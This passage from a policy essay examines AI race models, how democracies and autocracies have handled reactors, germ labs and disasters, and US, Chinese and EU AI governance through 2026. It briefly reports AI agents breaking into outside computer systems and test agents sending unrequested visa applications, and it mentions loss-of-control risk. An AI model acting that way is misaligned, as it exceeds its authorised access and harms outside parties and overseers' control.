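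A larger lead may not always be safer. A competitor that has caught up has a fair chance of winning later with a safer version, so it can wait, but one that is still behind may expect to lose if it waits. Export controls that keep a hostile rival a year behind might therefore make it either give up or gamble, depending on how good its existing technology is.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. Suppose a state can deploy a weak system with a 2 per cent chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20 per cent chance, and will accept a risk of up to 15 per cent for the extra power. It deploys the weak one. If researchers then reduce the powerful system's risk to 12 per cent, the state switches to it, and the risk to everyone else rises from 2 per cent to 12. The research makes the world safer only once it brings the powerful system's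 risk below 2 per cent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds this effect when competitors aren't yet using the riskiest technologies. If they already are, making those technologies safer doesn't prompt a switch to something riskier. An assessor should therefore look at what a steward releases after a safety breakthrough as well as at the breakthrough itself.

### Whether rivals can hold back together

In a 2019 paper on cooperation in AI development, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield describe the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. They explain that all developers would be better off cooperating, but each believes it is in its own interest not to (quoted in Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). If that belief is correct whatever the others do, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and good intentions alone won't stop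 it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the belief that racing is in an actor's own interest. Racing makes opponents more likely to race and increases dangers that the racer shares, so a self-interested actor may do better by holding back. Whether this is true depends on how large the dangers are compared with the rewards.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit. Each company can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to racing flat out. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. A pause doesn't remove this risk immediately, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety research catches up.

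Suppose that racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster, that both companies' profits grow by 20 per cent a year if they race, and that safety research advances at half their top speed. Keeping pace with safety research would halve their profit growth to 10 per cent. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, both companies earn more by keeping pace only if the disaster risk from racing exceeds about 10 per cent a year. Few members of the public would accept a risk of 5 per cent a year, but both companies would still prefer to race. If the companies also counted the public's losses, restraint would be easier to sustain.

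Even when both companies would be better off holding back, each has to resist racing ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low enough, the companies can't sustain permanent restraint. When it is high enough, holding back is an equilibrium and racing isn't. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but racing remains possible even when that research advances almost as fast as the companies do.

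Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that can hide an improved model until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases danger, but the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the companies keep watching each other, and the threat of a future race can lead both to hold back now. Transparency is therefore more likely to help when rivals can respond to what they see, for example under an agreement that lets either side resume work if the other breaks it.

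States might also trade technology for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it.

Legal risk may keep companies from cooperating on safety. Felstead lists ways they could cooperate, such as testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot exercise. But American competition law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and Felstead thinks even a small chance of prosecution may deter them. If a company blames its rivals for its haste, it is fair to ask whether it has sought permission to make such an agreement.

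### An experiment with human players

Researchers have also tested people's behaviour in simulated races. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a basic race in which developers who act safely give up some of their payoff and those who ignore safety move faster. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned a similar race into an online game and analysed the choices of 338 people.

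Each participant played a company competing with one other company. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one in five chance of being the last. The company that had gone further won 100 units of the game's currency, with the prize split if they tied. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

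Choosing Unsafe once was enough to beat an opponent who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90 per cent, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would expect to earn about 99 units, despite a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 per cent group later, and their main findings come from exploratory analyses, where it is easier to mistake chance patterns for real ones.

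The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis included first-round choices (p = 0.048, against p = 0.113 without them). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were.

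Every participant was in a race, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without a rival. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, which makes it more like a product recall than a disaster that harms everybody. An online volunteer playing for about nine rounds also has no board, regulator or reputation to worry about. The copying result is consistent with the models in which one competitor's carelessness spreads, but it is little evidence of how often an AI company would behave that way.

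### What an assessor can observe

Some of the inputs to these models leave public traces, but each also needs an assumption that no outsider can check.

| Input | What an assessor can look at | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | Test scores, release dates, computing power | How good the unreleased models are, and how much safety the lead allows |
| Enmity | Sales or security a rival would lose by coming second; agreements between the two | How the rival would rank a safe defeat against a disaster |
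| Number of competitors | Companies and states with models near the frontier | Whether there are secret projects |
| Information | Published results, inspection rights | What each side learns by spying |
| Decisiveness | Whether earlier leaders kept their customers or military advantage | Whether a much more powerful AI would make the first lead permanent |
| Risk and cost of disaster | Incidents, failed tests, liability laws | The true probability, and whether those in charge would feel the cost |

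These assumptions can matter more than the observations. Suppose an assessor thinks a company's lead is between 0.1 and 0.3 and its rival's enmity is between 0.2 and 1. The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* then gives a safety level anywhere from 0.1 to 1, which is almost the whole scale. A disaster probability from such a model is therefore not a reliable forecast.

The direction of an effect can be more reliable than its size. In the models of both Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., lower enmity never makes a race more dangerous, while more information or a closer race can help or hurt depending on the circumstances. For an assessor, reduced hostility between rivals is therefore a more reliable sign of lower risk than a change in who is ahead. The most useful evidence about a particular steward is what it did when a competitor was about to overtake it.

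## How democracies and autocracies have handled other dangerous technologies

Governments have been responsible for nuclear reactors, germ laboratories and coal mines for far longer than for AI, long enough to compare the records of democracies and autocracies. But governments of the same type can have different institutions. An elected government can run a weapons laboratory in total secrecy, for example, and a one-party state can let engineers criticise a reactor design in print. To learn anything about AI from the comparison, an assessor needs to know which institutions affected safety.

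### What regime type changes

Before a fault can be fixed, somebody has to find it and tell a person with the power to act on it. In an autocracy, the report can usually go only up a chain of officials whose promotions depend on their superiors. In a democracy, an inspector whose boss ignores her can also go to a reporter or an opposition politician, and a victim can sue, which may force a company to hand over internal documents. The press and the courts can help only if somebody outside learns that something is wrong, so they are least useful for classified programmes.

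Because voters can remove a leader who lets a disaster happen, the leader has a reason to prevent one, but also a reason to hide one until after the election. Voters are better at judging the response to a disaster than the preparation for it. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with presidential election results and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. They estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of later damage.

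An autocrat can often act faster because he doesn't have to wait for hearings, a new law or a court's approval. He may also look further ahead, since a ruler who expects to stay in power for twenty years has a reason to care about a danger fifteen years away, though one who expects a coup soon does not.

Industry can capture a regulator under either system, so that it serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. In a democracy, firms can do this with campaign donations and well-paid jobs for retired inspectors. Where the state owns the industry, the plant manager and the inspector may report to the same minister.

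### Selectorate theory

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, sets out selectorate theory, which tries to explain a leader's behaviour by one motive, the wish to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. In a democracy the coalition is roughly half the voters, and in a one-party state it may be a few thousand officials and generals.

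A leader can reward the coalition with private goods, such as cash, contracts and villas, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Suppose a leader can spend $100 million either on reactor inspections worth $10 to each person in the country or on cash for the coalition. If the coalition has one million members, each would get $100 in cash, so they would prefer the cash. If it has 20 million, each would get only $5, so they would prefer the inspections. The two options are equal at 10 million. In general, a programme that costs C and is worth b to each person is the better reward only when the coalition has more than C/b members.

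The loyalty of a leader's coalition also depends on the size of the selectorate. If a leader draws a coalition of one million from a selectorate of 100 million, a member who backs a challenger has about a 1 per cent chance of a place in the new coalition. Members will therefore put up with a lot of bad policy before they defect. In a two-party democracy the chance is closer to half, so the leader has to perform better to keep their support.

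The theory predicts that autocrats will neglect safety when the victims are outside the coalition, such as miners or villagers near a chemical plant, but that they will have more reason to invest in it when the danger would reach the coalition itself. Suppose the same $100 million would cut the chance of losing control of an AI system by one percentage point, and a loss of control would destroy privileges worth $50,000 to each of the million coalition members. The programme is then worth $500 to each member, five times the $100 each would receive if the money were handed out as cash. Under the theory, neither autocrats nor democratic leaders have much reason to protect people in other countries, who are outside their coalitions.

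The evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that most of the book's statistical results disappear once the analysis controls properly for democracy. If they are right, coalition size may be a less important part of democracy than the theory implies.

### Disasters, famines and death ceilings

Natural disasters allow a fairly clean comparison, because governments don't cause earthquakes but do affect building standards, warnings and rescue. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) analysed annual deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Kahn estimated that a country of 100 million people would have 764 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per head rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

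Democracies tend to be richer, so comparing death tolls alone would credit democracy for lives saved by wealth. Kahn took income into account, but other differences are harder to separate. Costa (2012) notes in *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* that earlier studies linked lower death tolls to lower inequality and lower corruption as well as to democracy. All three often occur in the same countries, and nobody can assign countries to regimes at random. A government has less to hide after an earthquake than after an explosion at its own laboratory, so the democratic advantage might be larger for man-made hazards.

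The economist Amartya Sen claimed that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. A free press reports hunger early, and a government facing an election can't ignore it. His main contrast is between India and China. Since independence, India has had no famine on the scale of China's between 1959 and 1961, when around 30 million people died. China's local officials had exaggerated their harvests so much that at the height of the famine, according to Sen, the leadership believed it had 100 million more tonnes of grain than it did. Critics point to food crises in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, both under elected governments. How far these cases count against Sen depends on how one defines a famine and a functioning democracy.

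Sen didn't think democracy protected people as well from less visible harms as it did from famine. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate in the 1980s was about 12 per thousand, against 7 in China. For India's 781 million people, that difference meant 3.9 million extra deaths a year, which adds up to more deaths every eight years than the Chinese famine caused. Few of those deaths made the news. If Sen is right, a democracy should respond better to a spectacular AI accident than to one that does a little damage to many people.

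An autocracy can try to use targets, instead of voters and reporters, to hold officials accountable. In 2004 China gave each province "death ceilings", or limits on deaths from traffic accidents, fires, mining and other causes. Exceeding a ceiling hurt an official's chances of promotion. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared reported deaths with the ceilings. If officials had reported honestly, about as many provinces should have finished just above a ceiling as just below it. In every category, the number of provinces dropped sharply just above the ceiling, which suggests that officials were adjusting the figures.

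Some of the improvement may still have been real. China's official total of accidental deaths fell from about 127,000 in 2005 to about 72,000 in 2012, and Fisman and Wang found larger declines where provinces also gave city officials safety incentives. But the officials who reported the deaths also benefited from low numbers, so we can't tell from the data how much of the decline was manipulation. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone designing such incentives to imagine being the inspector, who can respond by making things safer or by manipulating the measure.

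*Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* (Nian, 2023) explains that this problem is particularly severe in China because the central government relies heavily on economic growth figures to judge local leaders and lacks other sources of information, such as media exposure and protests, that might contradict them. An AI developer in any country has a similar problem if its staff run the tests that determine their own bonuses.

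### Four accidents

Two accidents happened within a week of each other in 1979. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a stuck valve let cooling water escape and about half of a reactor's core melted, though little radiation reached the public. In the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory and killed at least 66 people. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. In 2011 a tsunami cut off power at Fukushima, in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

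| Accident | What insiders knew beforehand | Who could have prevented it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant in 1977, and an engineer at the manufacturer warned that operators might respond wrongly | The manufacturer or the federal regulator, by passing on the warning | Within hours, though the company played down the damage |
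| Sverdlovsk | The military was producing anthrax beside a city | Military commanders, with no outside inspector | Officials blamed tainted meat until President Yeltsin admitted a military cause in 1992 |
| Chernobyl | Tests in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power | The designers and their ministry, or the supervisor on the night | Nearly three days later, after a Swedish plant detected radiation |
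| Fukushima | In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, against the 5.7 metres it had planned for | TEPCO or the regulator | The same evening, but TEPCO took two months to confirm a meltdown |

The democracies did little better before the accidents. In all three reactor cases, someone had found the danger months or years earlier, but the people who could have acted either didn't hear about it or didn't think it was urgent. A free press didn't help, because few reporters would have known to ask about a relief valve in Ohio.

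A Japanese parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2000, when an inspector reported that TEPCO was hiding damage, the regulator gave the company his name, and the public didn't hear about the falsified records until 2002. All this happened in a country with elections, courts and newspapers, so anyone assessing a democracy's AI regulator should also look at who appoints it, who pays it and where its staff work next.

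The regimes differed much more clearly after the accidents. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island reported within seven months, and the American industry set up an organization to share lessons between plants. Soviet representatives told an international meeting in 1986 that Chernobyl's operators were mainly to blame. An international advisory group shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

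After the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, the KGB seized hospital records, and two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes. For years, the American biologist Matthew Meselson found the Soviet explanation, contaminated meat, plausible. In the early 1990s, his team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory in early April 1979. A capable and well-connected outsider needed more than a decade and a change of regime to find the truth about one accident.

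A programme's military purpose can also lead to secrecy. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym, and the Soviet government didn't acknowledge the accident until 1989. Eleven days after the explosion, a reactor making plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale. The British public heard about the fire within days, and the government banned the sale of milk from nearby farms. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full inquiry report because he feared it would endanger nuclear cooperation with the United States, and it wasn't released until 1988.

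These cases are all famous, so they can't show how often each kind of regime has accidents. An autocracy that conceals its accidents well will also look safer in any count of them.

### Whether China forgets its disasters

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, apply this history to AI. They argue that Chinese censors keep accidents out of the news, so the public can't demand reform and businesses stay careless. They call the result "disaster amnesia" and think it helps explain why Chinese society is so optimistic about new technology. Officials also hide accidents from their superiors to protect their careers, so small accidents grow into large ones.

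The evidence that officials hide early warnings is strong. At least a million people in China contracted HIV through the blood trade in the 1990s while local officials suppressed reports, and many of those officials were later promoted. After the government covered up the SARS outbreak for about four months, it spent $850 million on public health systems to prevent a repeat. Yet, as Drexel and Kelley recount, critical weeks passed between the first recorded COVID case in Wuhan and the government's acknowledgement on 20 January 2020 that the virus spread between people. By then, seven million people had left the city. The improved reporting system failed because the people who were supposed to use it still had incentives to hide bad news.

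The evidence for amnesia is weaker. Drexel and Kelley cite a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 per cent of Americans. But about 70 per cent of respondents in India and Peru said the same, and both countries hold elections and have newspapers that report disasters. Rapid economic growth may explain Chinese optimism better than censorship does, and Drexel and Kelley note that China escaped poverty while its technology was advancing quickly. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that optimism alone doesn't make China more dangerous, and that the concern is the loose safety culture behind it.

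China has also learned from some accidents. After the 2011 high-speed rail crash near Wenzhou, which killed 40 people, the government buried wreckage at the site, but it also cut train speeds and ordered inspections. Drexel and Kelley say the reforms that followed had limited effects on public safety, but the network has since grown several times larger without another crash on that scale. Official coal-mining deaths fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to fewer than 300 in 2020. Some of those figures may be false, but officials would have had to hide thousands of deaths a year to invent the whole decline. Much of the decline came from closing small, dangerous mines, which took political will more than public debate.

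Kelley said in 2023 that relatively few people in China were speaking out about the dangers of AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift over the previous two years in how China's AI community viewed and discussed safety. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* shows what censorship, or self-censorship, removes from this discussion. One Chinese translation of a Western essay replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". A financial news service published nearly all of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* but left out the paragraph that singled out the CCP as a threat.

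Chinese readers can learn in detail how an AI system might escape control, as long as no one blames the Communist Party. A serious accident at a Chinese laboratory with strong political connections would be a harder test of this openness. China's AI programme hadn't produced a crisis when Drexel and Kelley wrote, so they based their prediction of how Beijing would handle one on its response to epidemics and industrial accidents.

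### Whether AI misleads autocrats

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make it even harder for autocrats to get accurate information. Every government needs to find out whether its policies are working. Democracies learn this from elections, protests and hostile newspapers, while autocracies depend on petitions, secret opinion polls and statistics from officials. An autocrat might hope to use machine learning, which finds patterns in data, to learn what people want without the risk of letting them speak openly.

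An autocrat's data, however, already reflect his rule. A system that learns to identify dissidents from past arrests will send the police back to the groups they already suspect, and the new arrests will seem to prove it right. A system that deletes online complaints removes warnings that a policy is failing. Similar biases occur in democracies, but there the people harmed can protest or sue. Farrell and colleagues expect an autocrat's systems to increasingly confirm what he already believes.

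Farrell (2023) later described the essay's bold statements as "plausibility claims" in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, and pointed to better evidence from Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. To test how well an AI system could learn to censor, Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. The abstract of his paper, which appears in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that accuracy fell as existing censorship and repression increased. People who are afraid don't write what they think, so the system's training data lacks the language it will need to recognise in a crisis.

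In Yang's simulations, adding more censored posts barely improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly. Yang and Roberts also conclude in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies is valuable for repressive AI. An autocracy can therefore partly make up for its censored data by collecting foreign data, and a language model trained on text from across the internet may already have much of what it needs. Law (2026) argues in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that foreign data is of limited use because people on Weibo use puns and coded phrases that don't appear on Western platforms. He reports that human censors still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist who hopes the censors will fail, but Yang's results also support his view.

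AI can be good enough for repression without being accurate about public opinion, because a state can use it to identify protesters without knowing why they are protesting. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that facial recognition and movement tracking have made it much harder for dissidents to organise anonymously, above all in Xinjiang.

Yang's experiment is also weak evidence about whether an autocracy could keep an advanced AI under control, because it concerned what frightened citizens won't write down. The result of a safety test comes from the model, so it doesn't depend on what the public dares to say. Officials who fear giving bad news could still keep it from the leader, as with the harvest reports in 1959. An assessor should ask who sees the raw test results and whether any of those people can safely contradict the project's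 director.

### Whether a frightened regime acts sooner

A ruling party's fear of losing power could make it more careful than this history suggests, and China's handling of its nuclear weapons is some evidence for this. For decades China stored most of its nuclear warheads away from its missiles. Analysts usually attribute this partly to China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first and partly to the party's determination to keep the weapons under central control. Storing the warheads separately left China more vulnerable to a surprise attack, but it also made an accidental or unauthorised launch less likely. The party might similarly accept a slower AI programme to keep control of its AI systems.

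Autocracies can also act on a huge scale once they recognise a danger. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union mobilised hundreds of thousands of workers and enclosed the ruined reactor in about seven months. China locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million, three days after it acknowledged that COVID was spreading between people. But in both cases officials had concealed the danger while it grew.

A ruler's fear can also lead him to appoint worse people. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes a dictator safer for the moment but makes losing power later more dangerous for him. He therefore appoints people for loyalty over competence, which makes serious mistakes more likely. A frightened ruler may want tight control over an AI project and still give it to someone who can't recognise a failed test or won't report one.

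Democracies can act quickly too. Four days after the Fukushima earthquake, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered Germany's seven oldest reactors to shut for three months, although nothing had gone wrong at any of them. Her government faced important regional elections that month, and opposition to nuclear power was strong. Voters could make an elected leader act fast, but only after they had seen a disaster.

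The democratic advantage in these cases comes mostly after an accident, when reporters investigate, commissions publish their findings and engineers change the designs. This works for hazards such as reactors and railways, where a society can survive a terrible accident and learn from it. It is a serious limitation for AI, because learning after the fact would be no use if nobody could reverse a loss of control.

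Very few projects in history have had to consider whether they might kill everyone on Earth. The Manhattan Project did before the first atomic test in 1945, when its physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it would not. But a small group of scientists and officers settled the question in secret, and voters, newspapers and courts couldn't object because they didn't know the project existed. Democracy will offer little protection if an AI project takes a comparable risk in similar secrecy.

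## What governments have done about AI risk

Governments began to make policy specifically for frontier AI in 2023, so their records are short, and none has yet faced an AI catastrophe. An assessor can still check which powers each government has taken, whether it has used them, and which ones it gave up when they became inconvenient. The five questions apply to governments as well as companies: whether it can see the danger, whether it can stop, whether it benefits from stopping, who holds it accountable, and whether these conditions would survive a new leader or a stronger rival.

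Governments often have either the power or the incentive to act on AI risk, but not both. One government may be legally able to block a dangerous model but want its economic benefits too much to do so. Another may fear the same model but have no law that applies to the company behind it.

### The United States

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplies for national defence, to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found. The order gave nobody the power to block a release, but officials would hear about the most powerful models even if companies preferred not to disclose them.

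According to the legal publisher Mondaq (2026), President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had lasted less than 15 months, and companies' legal duty to report ended with it. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up soon after Biden signed the order, survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements to test major developers' models before release for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Companies had some reason to want the testing, because government scientists know things about weapons that a company can't easily learn for itself, but they had much less reason to defend the duty to report.

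In June 2026 Trump partly changed course with an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out a compulsory licence, so a developer can refuse to take part, and the order gives officials no way to block a release whatever they find. The tests do not cover pathogens or loss of control.

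The industry appears to have influenced these terms. Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft allowed the government 90 days with a model, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. Thirty days may be enough to test a model's hacking skills. But Trump seems unlikely to impose a compulsory review against the industry's wishes, given that he shortened a voluntary one after its calls.

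By September several companies' AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, and some of the companies' own leaders were asking for regulation. On 29 September executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists what they promised:

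- internal controls on models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that hears from the internal team and the auditor

None of these promises requires a company to publish the auditor's findings, or to stop if they are bad. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that it seems to have no legal force. Crowell & Moring also points out that Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from similar companies in 2023. Three years later, the models are much more powerful, and the US government still relies mainly on promises to restrain their developers.

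On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, until around the start of February 2027. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the task force has asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last could cover loss of control, which the June order left out.

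Clayton has also said that the task force is considering requiring developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He gave the example of Anthropic agents that sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Such a requirement would restore some of what the government lost in 2025, but nobody outside the government can yet tell whether the task force will recommend it or whether Trump would accept it.

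Trump himself, however, has spoken against AI regulation. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports on his speech to leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November. He said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but he opposed any international regulation and anything else that would "control and stifle" the technology. Government testers hear such remarks too, and know that the president doesn't want them to find reasons to delay a release.

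Very little of this would bind the next president, who could revoke the June order and dissolve the task force as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order. The companies could simply stop following the accord. A statute would be harder to undo, since repealing one takes a vote in both houses of Congress. Several states have passed AI safety laws, and in October 2026 Congress was considering a federal one, the FRONTIER Act, which includes provisions on risk management and independent evaluation. But Trump has ruled out federal regulation and could veto it. Judging by the record since 2023, government testers will probably still be working after the next presidential election, but what companies have to tell them will depend on who wins.

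### China

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The regulator can refuse to register a service or take it offline later. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. No American official has comparable power over chatbot releases.

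The assessment mostly tests for unwanted content. A technical standard from February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, lists 31 risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination, theft of trade secrets, invasion of privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The developer must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

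That pass mark, which allows 100 bad answers out of 1,000, suits errors that are merely embarrassing, such as an occasional insult to the party, because the regulator can deal with them as they appear. If the questions were about making a pathogen more infectious, even one accurate answer to the wrong person might do too much harm. The 2024 standard told developers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The registration rules also don't apply to a model that a company uses only in its own research, where loss of control might begin.

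China's new rules on human-like AI show that Beijing can make powerful firms give up a popular feature when it chooses. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover chatbots that imitate a person's character and form emotional relationships with users. A December 2025 draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine and to have a human step in if a user threatened suicide. Two of the country's largest technology companies prepared to withdraw products before the deadline, according to the *South China Morning Post*'s *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). The rules were meant to protect users from emotional dependence, which is a real harm but far less severe than a catastrophe.

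China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. The second version, from September 2025, discusses catastrophic risks, including loss of human control and AI assistance with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, so developers face no penalty for ignoring it. In the summer of 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should be "always under human control" and called for more laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These proposals are more specific than anything Trump has offered, but they are measures still to be taken.

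In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the American and British safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. They found that it was a coalition of existing bodies, centred on Tsinghua University, and that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. It didn't appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, did test them, and a few of their tests covered dangerous chemistry, but Singer and colleagues could not always tell how good the tests were.

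Singer and colleagues think the association's leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risk, including Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. But Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed the association mostly to gain a place in global discussions, and that its immediate priority was economic growth. They suggested that the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July would be an early test of the group's influence at home. Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international AI organization at the conference, which fits their view that the government values AI safety mainly as diplomacy.

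The association gives worried scientists a respectable way to raise concerns with the leadership, which matters in a system where bad news has trouble reaching the top, but they still can't stop a release. Because the regulator doesn't publish its assessments, scientists outside the system can't check whether a model passed easily, barely, or after someone privately pressured the regulator.

China could fairly easily extend its AI regulation from controlling content to preventing catastrophes. Companies already have to file with the regulator, which can refuse approval, so it would only need to add serious tests for dangerous capabilities. An assessor should watch for such tests more closely than for another speech or framework.

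### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has the most detailed AI statute of the four governments. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

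A different part of the Act sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, scoring borrowers, helping the police, or running medical devices. The first of these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards weren't ready and that companies needed relief from the cost. The same law also banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

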